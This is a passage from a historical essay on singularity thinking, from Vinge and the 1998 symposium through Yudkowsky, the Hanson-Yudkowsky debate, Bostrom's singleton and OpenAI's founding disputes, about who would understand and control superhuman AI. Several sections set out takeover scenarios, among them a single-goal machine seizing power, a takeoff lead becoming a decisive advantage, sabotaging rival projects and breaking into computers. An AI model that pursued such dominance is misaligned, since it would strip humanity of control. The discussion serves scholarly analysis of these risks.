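In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors and treat those who remained unaltered kindly. They might even give the stay-behinds "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Both there and in Bernal's human zoo, the inhabitants would have food and comfort but be mistaken about who was in charge.

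### How amplification divides people

If the superhuman mind is a machine, all humans are on the same side of the gap in understanding. A professor of computer science might know better than a plumber how the machine began, but neither could follow what it was doing now. If the superhuman mind belongs to a person, the gap separates one group of people from another. If a thousand people received implants that made them as much cleverer than their neighbours as humans are than dogs, they would understand the new technology, and no amount of schooling would help the other eight billion catch up.

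This is still a case of "no human understands" only if the thousand don't count as human. Most people would probably say they are human, since they would have human parents, bank accounts and votes. If they are human, Vinge's singularity closely resembles the older worry about a learned class. In Bernal's account, a few people come to power because they understand more than everyone else. Implants partly reverse this order, because people who already have money or the right connections can obtain the superior understanding.

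Not every kind of amplification would create such an elite. A search engine helps anyone with an internet connection, and Vinge thought that amplification through the internet was advancing fastest. A direct link to the brain could create an elite, because he thought that a high-capacity link would be very hard to add to an adult brain and that researchers might have to put it in place while the brain was forming in the embryo. He proposed trying this on animals. If people also needed the link before birth, an adult without it could not catch up at any price, although her children might.

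Amplified people might also be in the minority for only a short time. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined that by 2099 almost everyone who still had a biological brain would have implants. He wrote that people who did not have them would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues with those who do". In his forecast, only a small group no longer understands. This might be more peaceful than a world where most people don't understand, though hardly more pleasant for those without implants.

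### The 1998 symposium

Vinge's idea attracted much discussion but little close criticism. To encourage more, Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. Good was invited but did not comment. Anyone could then join in for two weeks in September 1998 on an email list for Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits.

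Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity and would barely notice it. A small segment might advance beyond everyone else's view, but it would still need food, power and protection from the envy of the people it left behind. Its command over physical things would depend on dealing with the rest of humanity. Vinge replied that the transcendent creatures would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the "stay-behinds".

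This exchange is about whether superior understanding leads to power. Veblen's engineers needed the cooperation of transport workers, and Bernal's laboratories needed outside labour. The majority can bargain with people it doesn't understand by withholding things they need if Benford is right, but not if Vinge is. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, sided with Benford, at least for the early stages. He argued that even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so it would have to work largely at their pace. Vinge's answer depends on machines that can mine, build and repair without human help, so it assumes capable robots as well as superior intelligence.

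The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that very intelligent beings would want to rule, remarking that Richard Feynman never ran for President. He was right that intelligence and ambition are different traits, but this is only limited reassurance, since a few ambitious members of a superhuman elite might be enough to take power.

David Brin, another physicist turned novelist, had just published *The Transparent Society*, which argues that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. He told the symposium that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another to account, which requires information to flow freely. He thought a society with enormously powerful technology could not sustain itself without better accountability.

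Openness works best when outsiders can understand what they see. Even if the enhanced minority published every plan in full, the unenhanced might not be able to tell a benign plan from a dangerous one. Brin's proposal therefore seems to need several enhanced groups with different interests, each able to understand the others' plans and willing to warn the public. It would also help if ordinary people could tell when things were going badly for them and had some way to stop it.

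Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher in London, objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity. He argued that people would build the superintelligence, so they could influence its values, and those values would determine how it used its power. Unless someone made a serious mistake, he wrote, it would have the values of its creators. He thought one could therefore forecast the future, at least roughly, by asking what the most influential people were likely to want around the time the first superintelligence was built. He pictured the world entering one of a small number of possible tracks, then moving inexorably towards whatever state best satisfied the chosen values.

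On this view the builders don't need to understand what their machine is doing in order to have enormous power. They only need to have chosen its goals successfully. Samuel believed much the same about his draughts program, and Wiener's warning about war games applies to Bostrom's argument too, because a machine may follow the goal that its builders wrote down and not the one they meant. Bostrom acknowledged that the builders might make such a mistake, though in 1998 he treated it as an exception. (His later work is largely about how hard it would be to avoid.)

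### Can everyone else keep up?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked the symposium whether knowledge would spread fast enough to stop one small group from becoming totally dominant. If each advance helps its first users make the next one, the leaders' advantage grows. Trade, publication and imitation tend to reduce it. His example was the mobile phone, which Swedes had nicknamed "the yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost everyone who carried one was rich. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning a phone no longer indicated status.

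A simple model illustrates why speed matters. Suppose that the leaders' knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year and that everybody else makes up a tenth of the gap each year. The followers' knowledge will eventually settle at about 83 per cent of the leaders'. If the leaders instead double their knowledge every year, and the followers still make up a tenth of the gap, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. Even if the followers managed to learn, by the end of each year, everything that the leaders had known at the start of it, they would have only half as much knowledge as the leaders.

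Sandberg thought total dominance was unlikely, mainly because of specialisation. An advanced project needs experts in many fields, so a very small group can't get far ahead in everything, and if it hires the people it lacks, it is no longer very small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He also pointed out that the United States got nuclear weapons first but still failed to control them worldwide. These are good arguments about human experts, but they are weaker against a group whose machines can supply the missing expertise, which is what Good had imagined.

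Vinge replied that geography would matter less than it had. New technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would scrap even enormous investments in old ones. But he thought there might still be something like a "third world", spread through every country and perhaps varying from one city block to the next. He said this would mean acute social strains.

Hanson, an economist, doubted that progress would run away or that people would be unable to understand the result. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the designs had also become harder. He also argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it can't handle abstract ideas at all. Humans can handle them, and groups of humans already understand things that no single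 member does, so he saw no reason why people couldn't learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He still leaned towards the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. A superhuman might have a conscious self not much deeper than a human's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. In the discussion he settled on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This claim is easier to reconcile with the existence of an elite, because if a superhuman world is only very hard to understand, some people will presumably understand it better than others.

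### Joy and the passage about a tiny elite

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these arguments to a much larger audience with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The essay quotes a long passage about machines and power that people sometimes mistake for Joy's own writing. Joy had found it in an advance copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Kurzweil quotes the passage and identifies its author only on the next page as Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter.

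In his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski considers what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. People might let the machines make more and more decisions until the system became too complex for anybody to run without them. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide. If humans instead kept control, the average man might control his own car or computer, but "a tiny elite" would control large systems of machines.

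Kaczynski thought that a tiny elite already controlled such systems. He expected better techniques to give the elite more control over the masses, who would become superfluous because nobody needed their work. He thought a ruthless elite might exterminate them, a humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, and an elite of soft-hearted liberals might look after them as domestic animals. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage and was troubled enough to start showing it to friends.

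Kaczynski's passage is about control. He did not say that the elite would understand the machines better than other people did, and his argument works just as well for an elite of generals or heirs who have never written code. In his account, the elite is so dangerous because it no longer needs anybody's labour. The majority therefore loses the power to strike, which Veblen had counted on and Benford assumed would survive in some form.

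Joy's own main fear was nearly the opposite, that individuals or small groups would have the knowledge to cause mass destruction. Building an atomic bomb had taken rare materials and huge factories, so only governments could do it. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require far less, and some of their products to copy themselves, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

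Joy's remedy would need something like Dahl's guardians. Someone would have to decide which knowledge was too dangerous to pursue, and inspectors would have to understand it well enough to recognise it in a laboratory. Joy knew verification would be difficult, and he hoped scientists would adopt a strong code of ethics and companies would give up some privacy and secrecy. Kurzweil replied that banning broad areas of research would only drive the work underground and leave all the expertise with the least responsible people.

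### Kurzweil on falling prices

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped popularise virtual reality, worried in 2000 that technology might separate the very rich from everybody else so far that the two groups would hardly seem to belong to the same species. Kurzweil answered in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that every information technology goes through the same stages. At first it doesn't work very well and only an elite can afford it. Later it works better and is merely expensive, and in the end it works extremely well and costs almost nothing.

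Kurzweil, like Sandberg, used mobile phones as an example. Ten years earlier, a film character who took out a portable phone was sure to be very rich or powerful. Kurzweil expected medicine and brain implants to follow the same course as they became information technologies, and the price of the same performance to fall by about half each year. At that rate, an implant that cost $1 million would cost about $1,000 ten years later.

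Kurzweil was right about phones, and his argument seriously challenges the assumption that the rich will keep a new technology for themselves. But a ten-year wait matters much more for some technologies than for others. The first people to buy mobile phones did not gain control of the telephone industry. If the first people to have implants could design better ones within weeks, as a fast intelligence explosion would imply, then long before the price fell to $1,000 they might be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. Kurzweil expected a more gradual change, in which people would merge with their machines over several decades and the singularity would arrive in 2045. His forecast therefore leaves more time for prices to fall. Vinge thought that the world might be unrecognisable a month or two after the event, or even a day or two.

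Prices also don't fall by themselves. Kurzweil cited AIDS drugs, whose annual price per patient had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to nearly a hundred in poor countries. Much of that fall came after 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. Manufacturing had improved, but the original makers' patents had kept prices high until rival firms, campaigners and governments brought them down. The owners of a technology that gave them power over others would have more reason than a drug company to refuse to sell it.

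Even a cheap, universal technology gives most people access without understanding or control. A farmer with a smartphone can look up the price of maize in the nearest town, but he can't repair the phone's software or decide what the company that writes it will do next. Brain implants might narrow the gap between access and understanding, because having one would help the user understand more. Users still wouldn't necessarily control their implants, particularly if the manufacturer could update them.

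### A lifeboat for the rich

By 2010 critics were describing the singularity as a rich people's project. In a June 2010 *New York Times* article on the movement's wealthy admirers in Silicon Valley, the British journalist Andrew Orlowski said, "It is rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship." Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had announced Singularity University in 2009. It was unaccredited, and its offerings included a nine-day course for executives that cost $15,000.

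Orlowski's charge concerns wealth more than superior knowledge. A billionaire who funds research into longer lives or AI may understand no more biology or computing than the reporter who interviews him, but his money can buy him early access to the results and perhaps some control over the research. The executives on the nine-day course were paying for a better understanding, but a course that short could not give them the expertise of Bernal's ruling scientists.

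The charge may also have been unfair to many of the people involved, who sincerely believed that their work would benefit everybody and in some cases gave it away. But Kurzweil's argument about prices can't fully answer it, because even if the technology becomes cheaper, the people who get it first will still decide what direction it takes.

### Where the expert-only reading comes from

None of the founding texts defines the singularity as a point after which only experts understand technology. Good wrote that machines would leave "the intelligence of man" behind, and he made no exception for scientists. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the world would pass beyond "our" understanding, and in 1993 he included the researchers among those who might be taken by surprise. The philosopher David Chalmers doesn't single out a privileged group either. His careful 2010 analysis, *The Singularity*, defines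 a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

Vinge's definition leaves room for an elite. In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropian list, Hanson (1998) quotes him as saying that his two basic claims left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". A singularity in which a thousand enhanced people rule everyone else would fit both claims, and so would one in which everybody is enhanced or nobody survives. Vinge took the possibility of a sinister elite seriously, but he didn't make it part of his definition.

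Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born writer on technology, was one of two lesser-known contributors to the 1998 symposium who came closer to the expert-only reading. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had never been able to follow how their civilisation was developing. He expected progress to keep outpacing people without enhancements, while "research conglomerates" might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer's position and different people would reach it at different times.

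Damien Sullivan, a regular on the Extropian list, noticed that Vinge's claim was supposed to apply even to the people who were causing the change and adapting to it as it happened. He found this implausible. He thought those people could keep up, and that the rest of humanity could too with better education.

Both men were disagreeing with Vinge or revising him, which is further evidence that he did not mean the singularity to be something experts would understand. Neither defined the word that way, and there is no sign that later writers took the idea from them.

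The expert-only reading more likely comes from combining Vinge's idea with the older worry about scientific rulers. Vinge wrote about technology that people could no longer understand, while Bernal and Lapp wrote about a small class of experts whom the public could neither follow nor check. These ideas are easy to confuse, because an expert and a superhuman look much the same to someone who can't follow either. Vinge's remarks about amplification make them easier to confuse, as does the passage Joy quoted, if the reader assumes that anyone who controls a machine must also understand it. Many people could have combined the ideas independently, in conversation or in print, so there is no good reason to credit any one writer.

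## A small project that outruns the world, 2000 to 2018

From about 2000, people who took the singularity seriously argued less about who would understand the world after it and more about who would build the first superintelligent machine. Bostrom had given the reason in 1998, when he argued that the builders could choose the machine's values. A great deal would then depend on a few people in whichever laboratory built it first.

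### A team that would not rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who had argued about the singularity online as a teenager, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was 20. He thought a small team might write a program that could improve its own design and so set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) presented this as a race in which a careful team had to find money and people, work out how to give a self-improving machine stable goals, and finish before anyone else built a machine without such goals.

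He thought careless teams had the easier job. Faster computers help people find a working design by trial and error, even if they don't know why it works, but they don't help make its goals safe. So each year it took less brilliance to build a dangerous machine. He worried much less about terrorists than about well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, and he expected their machine to kill everyone, including them, rather than make them rulers.

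A team that solved the technical problems would still have to decide what its machine should do. Most people who considered this wanted to program in a few moral principles. Yudkowsky thought this was a bad idea even if it worked, because humanity would be stuck with whatever the programmers had got wrong or left out. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else.

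Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in this sense, is box B. On harder questions the machine would have to predict how Fred's opinions would change as he learned more, thought for longer and argued with other people. It would do the same for everyone alive, and act where the results agreed.

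The machine would consider the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, settled objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused preference held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky first wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen, but within two days he doubted that this rule belonged in the starting program. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down. It should also shut down or replace itself if it found that people would not want such a machine.

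Yudkowsky hoped the scheme would give rival groups less to fight about. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building the machine, worried about making a terrible mistake, and asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would never agree to program in the Qur'an, so the best they could hope for was that he would include everybody's extrapolated wishes. They would then have reason to do the same. The argument works only on people who admit they might be wrong, and Yudkowsky explicitly set aside projects whose members just wanted to rule the world.

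The proposal gives programmers no extra votes, but they would still have a good deal of power because they would choose the method of extrapolation, and different methods might lead humanity to different permanent arrangements. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". In Dahl's terms, the programmers would be guardians, though they would give up power after making that one decision.

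Anyone outside the team would also find it very hard to check the result. The machine might report that a wiser humanity would want something that most living people detest. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting. He thought the right machine could be more trustworthy than a politician, but the public would have only the programmers' word that they had built it.

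He considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was wary of this because a judge might veto moral progress. Even a good future would contain something horrifying to people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. A single judge chosen by the programmers would also be a weak check on them.

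Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the scheme discounted the politics that would come before the singularity. A government that learned that a private group was about to launch such a machine might well seize it, whatever the group intended. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two other objections: the program would be extremely difficult to write, and human values may not converge. If they don't, the machine would either do very little or need a rule for settling disagreements, which the programmers would have to supply.

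### Whether one project could get so far ahead

All this mattered only if one small team could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 symposium, didn't think one could. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2008 in a long series of posts on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. ("Foom" was their word for a machine's sudden leap in ability.) They disagreed mainly about what kind of knowledge makes a mind capable, and whether one group could keep that knowledge to itself.

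Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended on a few deep insights, and that a machine with the right design could acquire the detailed knowledge itself. He pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans have been to the Moon. Evolution seemed to have made an enormous difference to what the animal could do through a fairly small change in design.

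Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. If each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other to split, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team withdrew the control rods until the average reached about 1.0006, and the reaction began to grow by itself. Yudkowsky expected AI to have a similar threshold. A machine that crossed it might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, before anybody else had time to copy it.

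Hanson thought that capable minds and rich economies both depended on a vast number of mostly small pieces of knowledge. Each team discovers a few of them and gets the rest by buying, hiring and copying, much as Read's pencil company did. A team that kept its discoveries to itself, and therefore had little to trade, would usually fall behind teams that shared.

His best example was Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. Talented people made a serious attempt at self-improvement there, and they produced the mouse and some of the first hypertext. But the laboratory didn't take over the computer industry. Some of its staff left for Xerox, and other companies made most of the money.

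How far a secret discovery puts a team ahead depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Suppose a good AI needs 10,000 pieces of know-how, each of which improves it slightly. A team that secretly discovers ten of them is ahead by about a tenth of one per cent. Now suppose it needs five ideas, won't work without all of them, and every laboratory already has four. The team that finds the fifth has the only working machine. Even then, the team stays ahead only until someone else finds or steals the idea, so Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the machine to improve very quickly.

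Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before they worked out how to write an intelligent program from scratch. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, argued that copying brains might also let one group get far ahead, because the group could run many copies of its best researchers. That weakens Sandberg's 1998 argument from specialisation, since a project that can copy experts needs to recruit only one of each kind.

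Hanson also worried about what would happen if people believed Yudkowsky. Someone who expects the first project to win everything will treat the other projects as enemies in a total war, and will easily justify secrecy and haste. The belief could therefore cause a race even if it were false.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience narrowly favoured Yudkowsky before the debate and Hanson after it.

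### What happened to the knowledge

Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that the ideas would be simple. In 2008 Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. Cyc contributed very little to modern AI. The successful systems use fairly simple general methods and learn the details from data or practice. In October 2017 Google's London company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side because the program had not needed the knowledge that human players had accumulated over many centuries. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task and that general intelligence might require many such tools.

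*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders of OpenAI, a laboratory that opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015, changed their minds about what progress depended on. In February 2016 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that nobody could yet build AI because "we lack key ideas". He thought that such ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he thought that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The next month he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware.

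Hanson was right that the ideas would spread. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms and acknowledged it in its papers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that other laboratories could reproduce a published advance almost immediately. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. No small, secret team got far ahead of everyone else because it alone had the right idea. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had expected when he argued with Hanson.

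But the spread of ideas did not disperse power, because few people could afford to use them. Sutskever explained that an academic laboratory could once compete with Google, whose large clusters could run more experiments but not bigger ones. Once researchers learned to make hundreds of processors work on a single experiment, the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger. He guessed that building a machine with general human ability might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Karpathy wrote that new algorithms were "inert without the scale". A graduate student could understand the transformer but had no chance of training the largest models.

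Neither Hanson's argument nor Yudkowsky's depended much on what it cost to enter the race. Yudkowsky foresaw that computing power could partly replace brilliance, but he expected this to let more groups compete. Instead, the need for computing power kept most groups out at the leading edge. The evidence is also mostly about machines that people improved, so it is a much weaker guide to the machines Yudkowsky had in mind, which would mostly improve themselves.

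### Bostrom's singleton

Such a race might end in what Bostrom (2005) called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so might a democratic world republic, or a machine that stayed in the background and only stopped people from starting wars. The world power that Russell hoped for in 1924 might also have been a singleton.

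The term therefore applies whether or not the public has any say. Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races and stop a small group from using a technological lead to exploit everyone else. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because people can flee a bad state, copy better ones abroad, or hope that a more successful neighbour overtakes it. A singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom thought that good enough surveillance might make its rule permanent. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

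A single project could create one by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

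Bostrom described the rate at which a system improves during a takeoff as the skilled effort going into it, which he called optimisation power, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. Once a machine does much of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to optimisation power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

He compared leads in earlier technological races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Six months is therefore a realistic lead for a worked example. Suppose a takeoff makes a system about a thousand times as capable, which takes ten doublings, and the second project follows the same path six months later.

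If the takeoff lasts ten years, ability doubles once a year. A six-month lead is then half a doubling, so the leader is never more than about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. When the leader finishes, the follower is nine and a half years into its own takeoff. If the takeoff lasts one year, the leader would become up to 32 times as capable as the follower. If it lasts three months, ability doubles about every nine days. The leader finishes three months before the follower begins, and for those three months it is a thousand times as capable.

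In practice, a six-month lead would shrink or grow. A rival who stole the leader's program halfway through a three-month takeoff might be only days behind, while a leader that used its early advantage to sabotage other projects could make a small gap permanent. Turning greater ability into power over the physical world also takes time. Benford had argued in 1998 that a superior minority would still need food and protection from everyone else. Three months is little time to replace the world's farms and factories, though it might be enough to break into many computers.

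A group with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to try to conquer the world. Bostrom thought that human governments hold back partly because they have scruples, need many people's cooperation and can't be sure of winning. A machine with a single goal might have none of these reasons. If it took power, its builders would become an elite only if they still controlled it, and otherwise there would be no human elite.

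To guard against this, Bostrom proposed a principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought projects should commit to it early, while nobody knows who will win and everyone has something to gain from a promise that the winner will share.

### OpenAI's founders and the fear of a dictatorship

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014. The following May, Sam Altman, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would try to hire many of the field's top fifty or so people and hold the technology for the world through a non-profit.

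In June, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk and three other technology billionaires or founders, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. None of them was an AI researcher, and Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board. He was deliberately separating the people who understood the technology from the people who would control it. Musk replied, "Agree on all". (By November the planned board included Sutskever, and two outsiders were to join later.)

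In its public announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit and wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. The announcement did not mention a small group deciding for the world. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), a copy of the statement posted the same day, includes the words "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". The original wording at least hinted that the founders might not share everything.

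Three weeks later they discussed this privately. Someone whose name is redacted in the published emails had sent Musk an essay arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Sutskever summarised the problem in terms Yudkowsky would have recognised. If AI could improve suddenly, and an unsafe one was easier to build than a safe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

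In its announcement, OpenAI had talked about distributing AI itself, but by June 2016 it described its mission as spreading the benefits of AI (OpenAI, 2016). These promises are quite different, because a company can give everyone free medical advice from a machine while keeping the machine's design secret and deciding alone what it will and won't do.

The founders worried a great deal about DeepMind and responded by trying to get ahead of it. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever's July 2017 plan was for the company to produce the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Hanson had predicted a similar race, in which each side seeks a decisive lead because it fears that another side will gain one.

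The need to pay for hardware led to a fight over control. By summer 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a company that could raise money from investors. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start, though he wrote that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people. He wanted every member to have a deep understanding of technology, at least a basic knowledge of AI and "strong & sensible morals", in case the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Dahl's definition of guardianship also requires knowledge and virtue. As in Plato, the existing guardians would choose the new ones, and all but one of the sitting members would have to approve each appointment.

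On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposal gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what human minds can do. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the AGI in the end, but they no longer felt able to rely on that, because he had shown during the negotiation how important control was to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They saw no sense in creating a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

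Musk had apparently told the two researchers that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and Veblen would have agreed. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. They expected their expertise to lose its bargaining power just as the stakes became highest. They admitted that they had kept quiet about all this because they feared harming the relationship and had been thinking about their own shares. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

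The letters became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. They are good evidence of what the founders wrote to one another, but each side had an interest in which letters the public saw. OpenAI (2024) published the "less open" exchange to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, and said it had rejected his terms because no individual should have absolute control. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

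### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which is still on its website. In it, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its primary duty is to humanity, and that it expects to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, as Sutskever had warned privately. VentureBeat's *OpenAI intends to move to dismiss all claims of Elon Musk's lawsuit* points out that the Charter doesn't use the terms "open source" or "non-profit".

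The Charter does not define "unduly" or give any outsider the power to enforce the promise. It also gives the public no way to tell how much power is accumulating, which would become harder to judge as OpenAI published less. OpenAI asks people to trust its intentions, and Yudkowsky's programmers would have had to ask for the same trust.

In its most unusual clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. This would give both sides more time to be careful, and it is a more concrete commitment than most companies would make about a rival. But it would reduce the danger of a race by combining two leading projects into one, which would make the public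 more dependent on whoever ran it. OpenAI would also judge whether its rival's values were good enough.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. He expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not repeat the promise to stop competing.

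## Who understands frontier AI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI did publish less, as it had predicted in its Charter. Its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion adjustable numbers, and listed the text collections used to train it. GPT-4 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI's March 2023 report on it was about 100 pages long but left out the model's size and the hardware, data and method used to train it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

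Companies know how they built their frontier models and mostly keep it to themselves. They know much less about how a finished model arrives at its answers, which their own researchers have only partly explained.

### Secrecy, money and people

Researchers at Stanford try to measure this secrecy with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives a company up to 100 points, one for each thing it discloses, such as the source of its training data or the amount of computing power it used. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024, and about 40 in December 2025. The latest drop probably overstates the change, because the researchers had revised the questions and added new companies. Companies were especially secretive about data and computing power. IBM disclosed the most, scoring 95, but its models are not among the most capable and so matter little to this dispute.

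Nearly all the leading models now come from companies. Stanford's annual AI Index attributed almost 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. The list of models comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff select them for reasons such as record performance, frequent citation or wide use. Other criteria might produce a different list, but a frontier model built by a university would still be hard to find.

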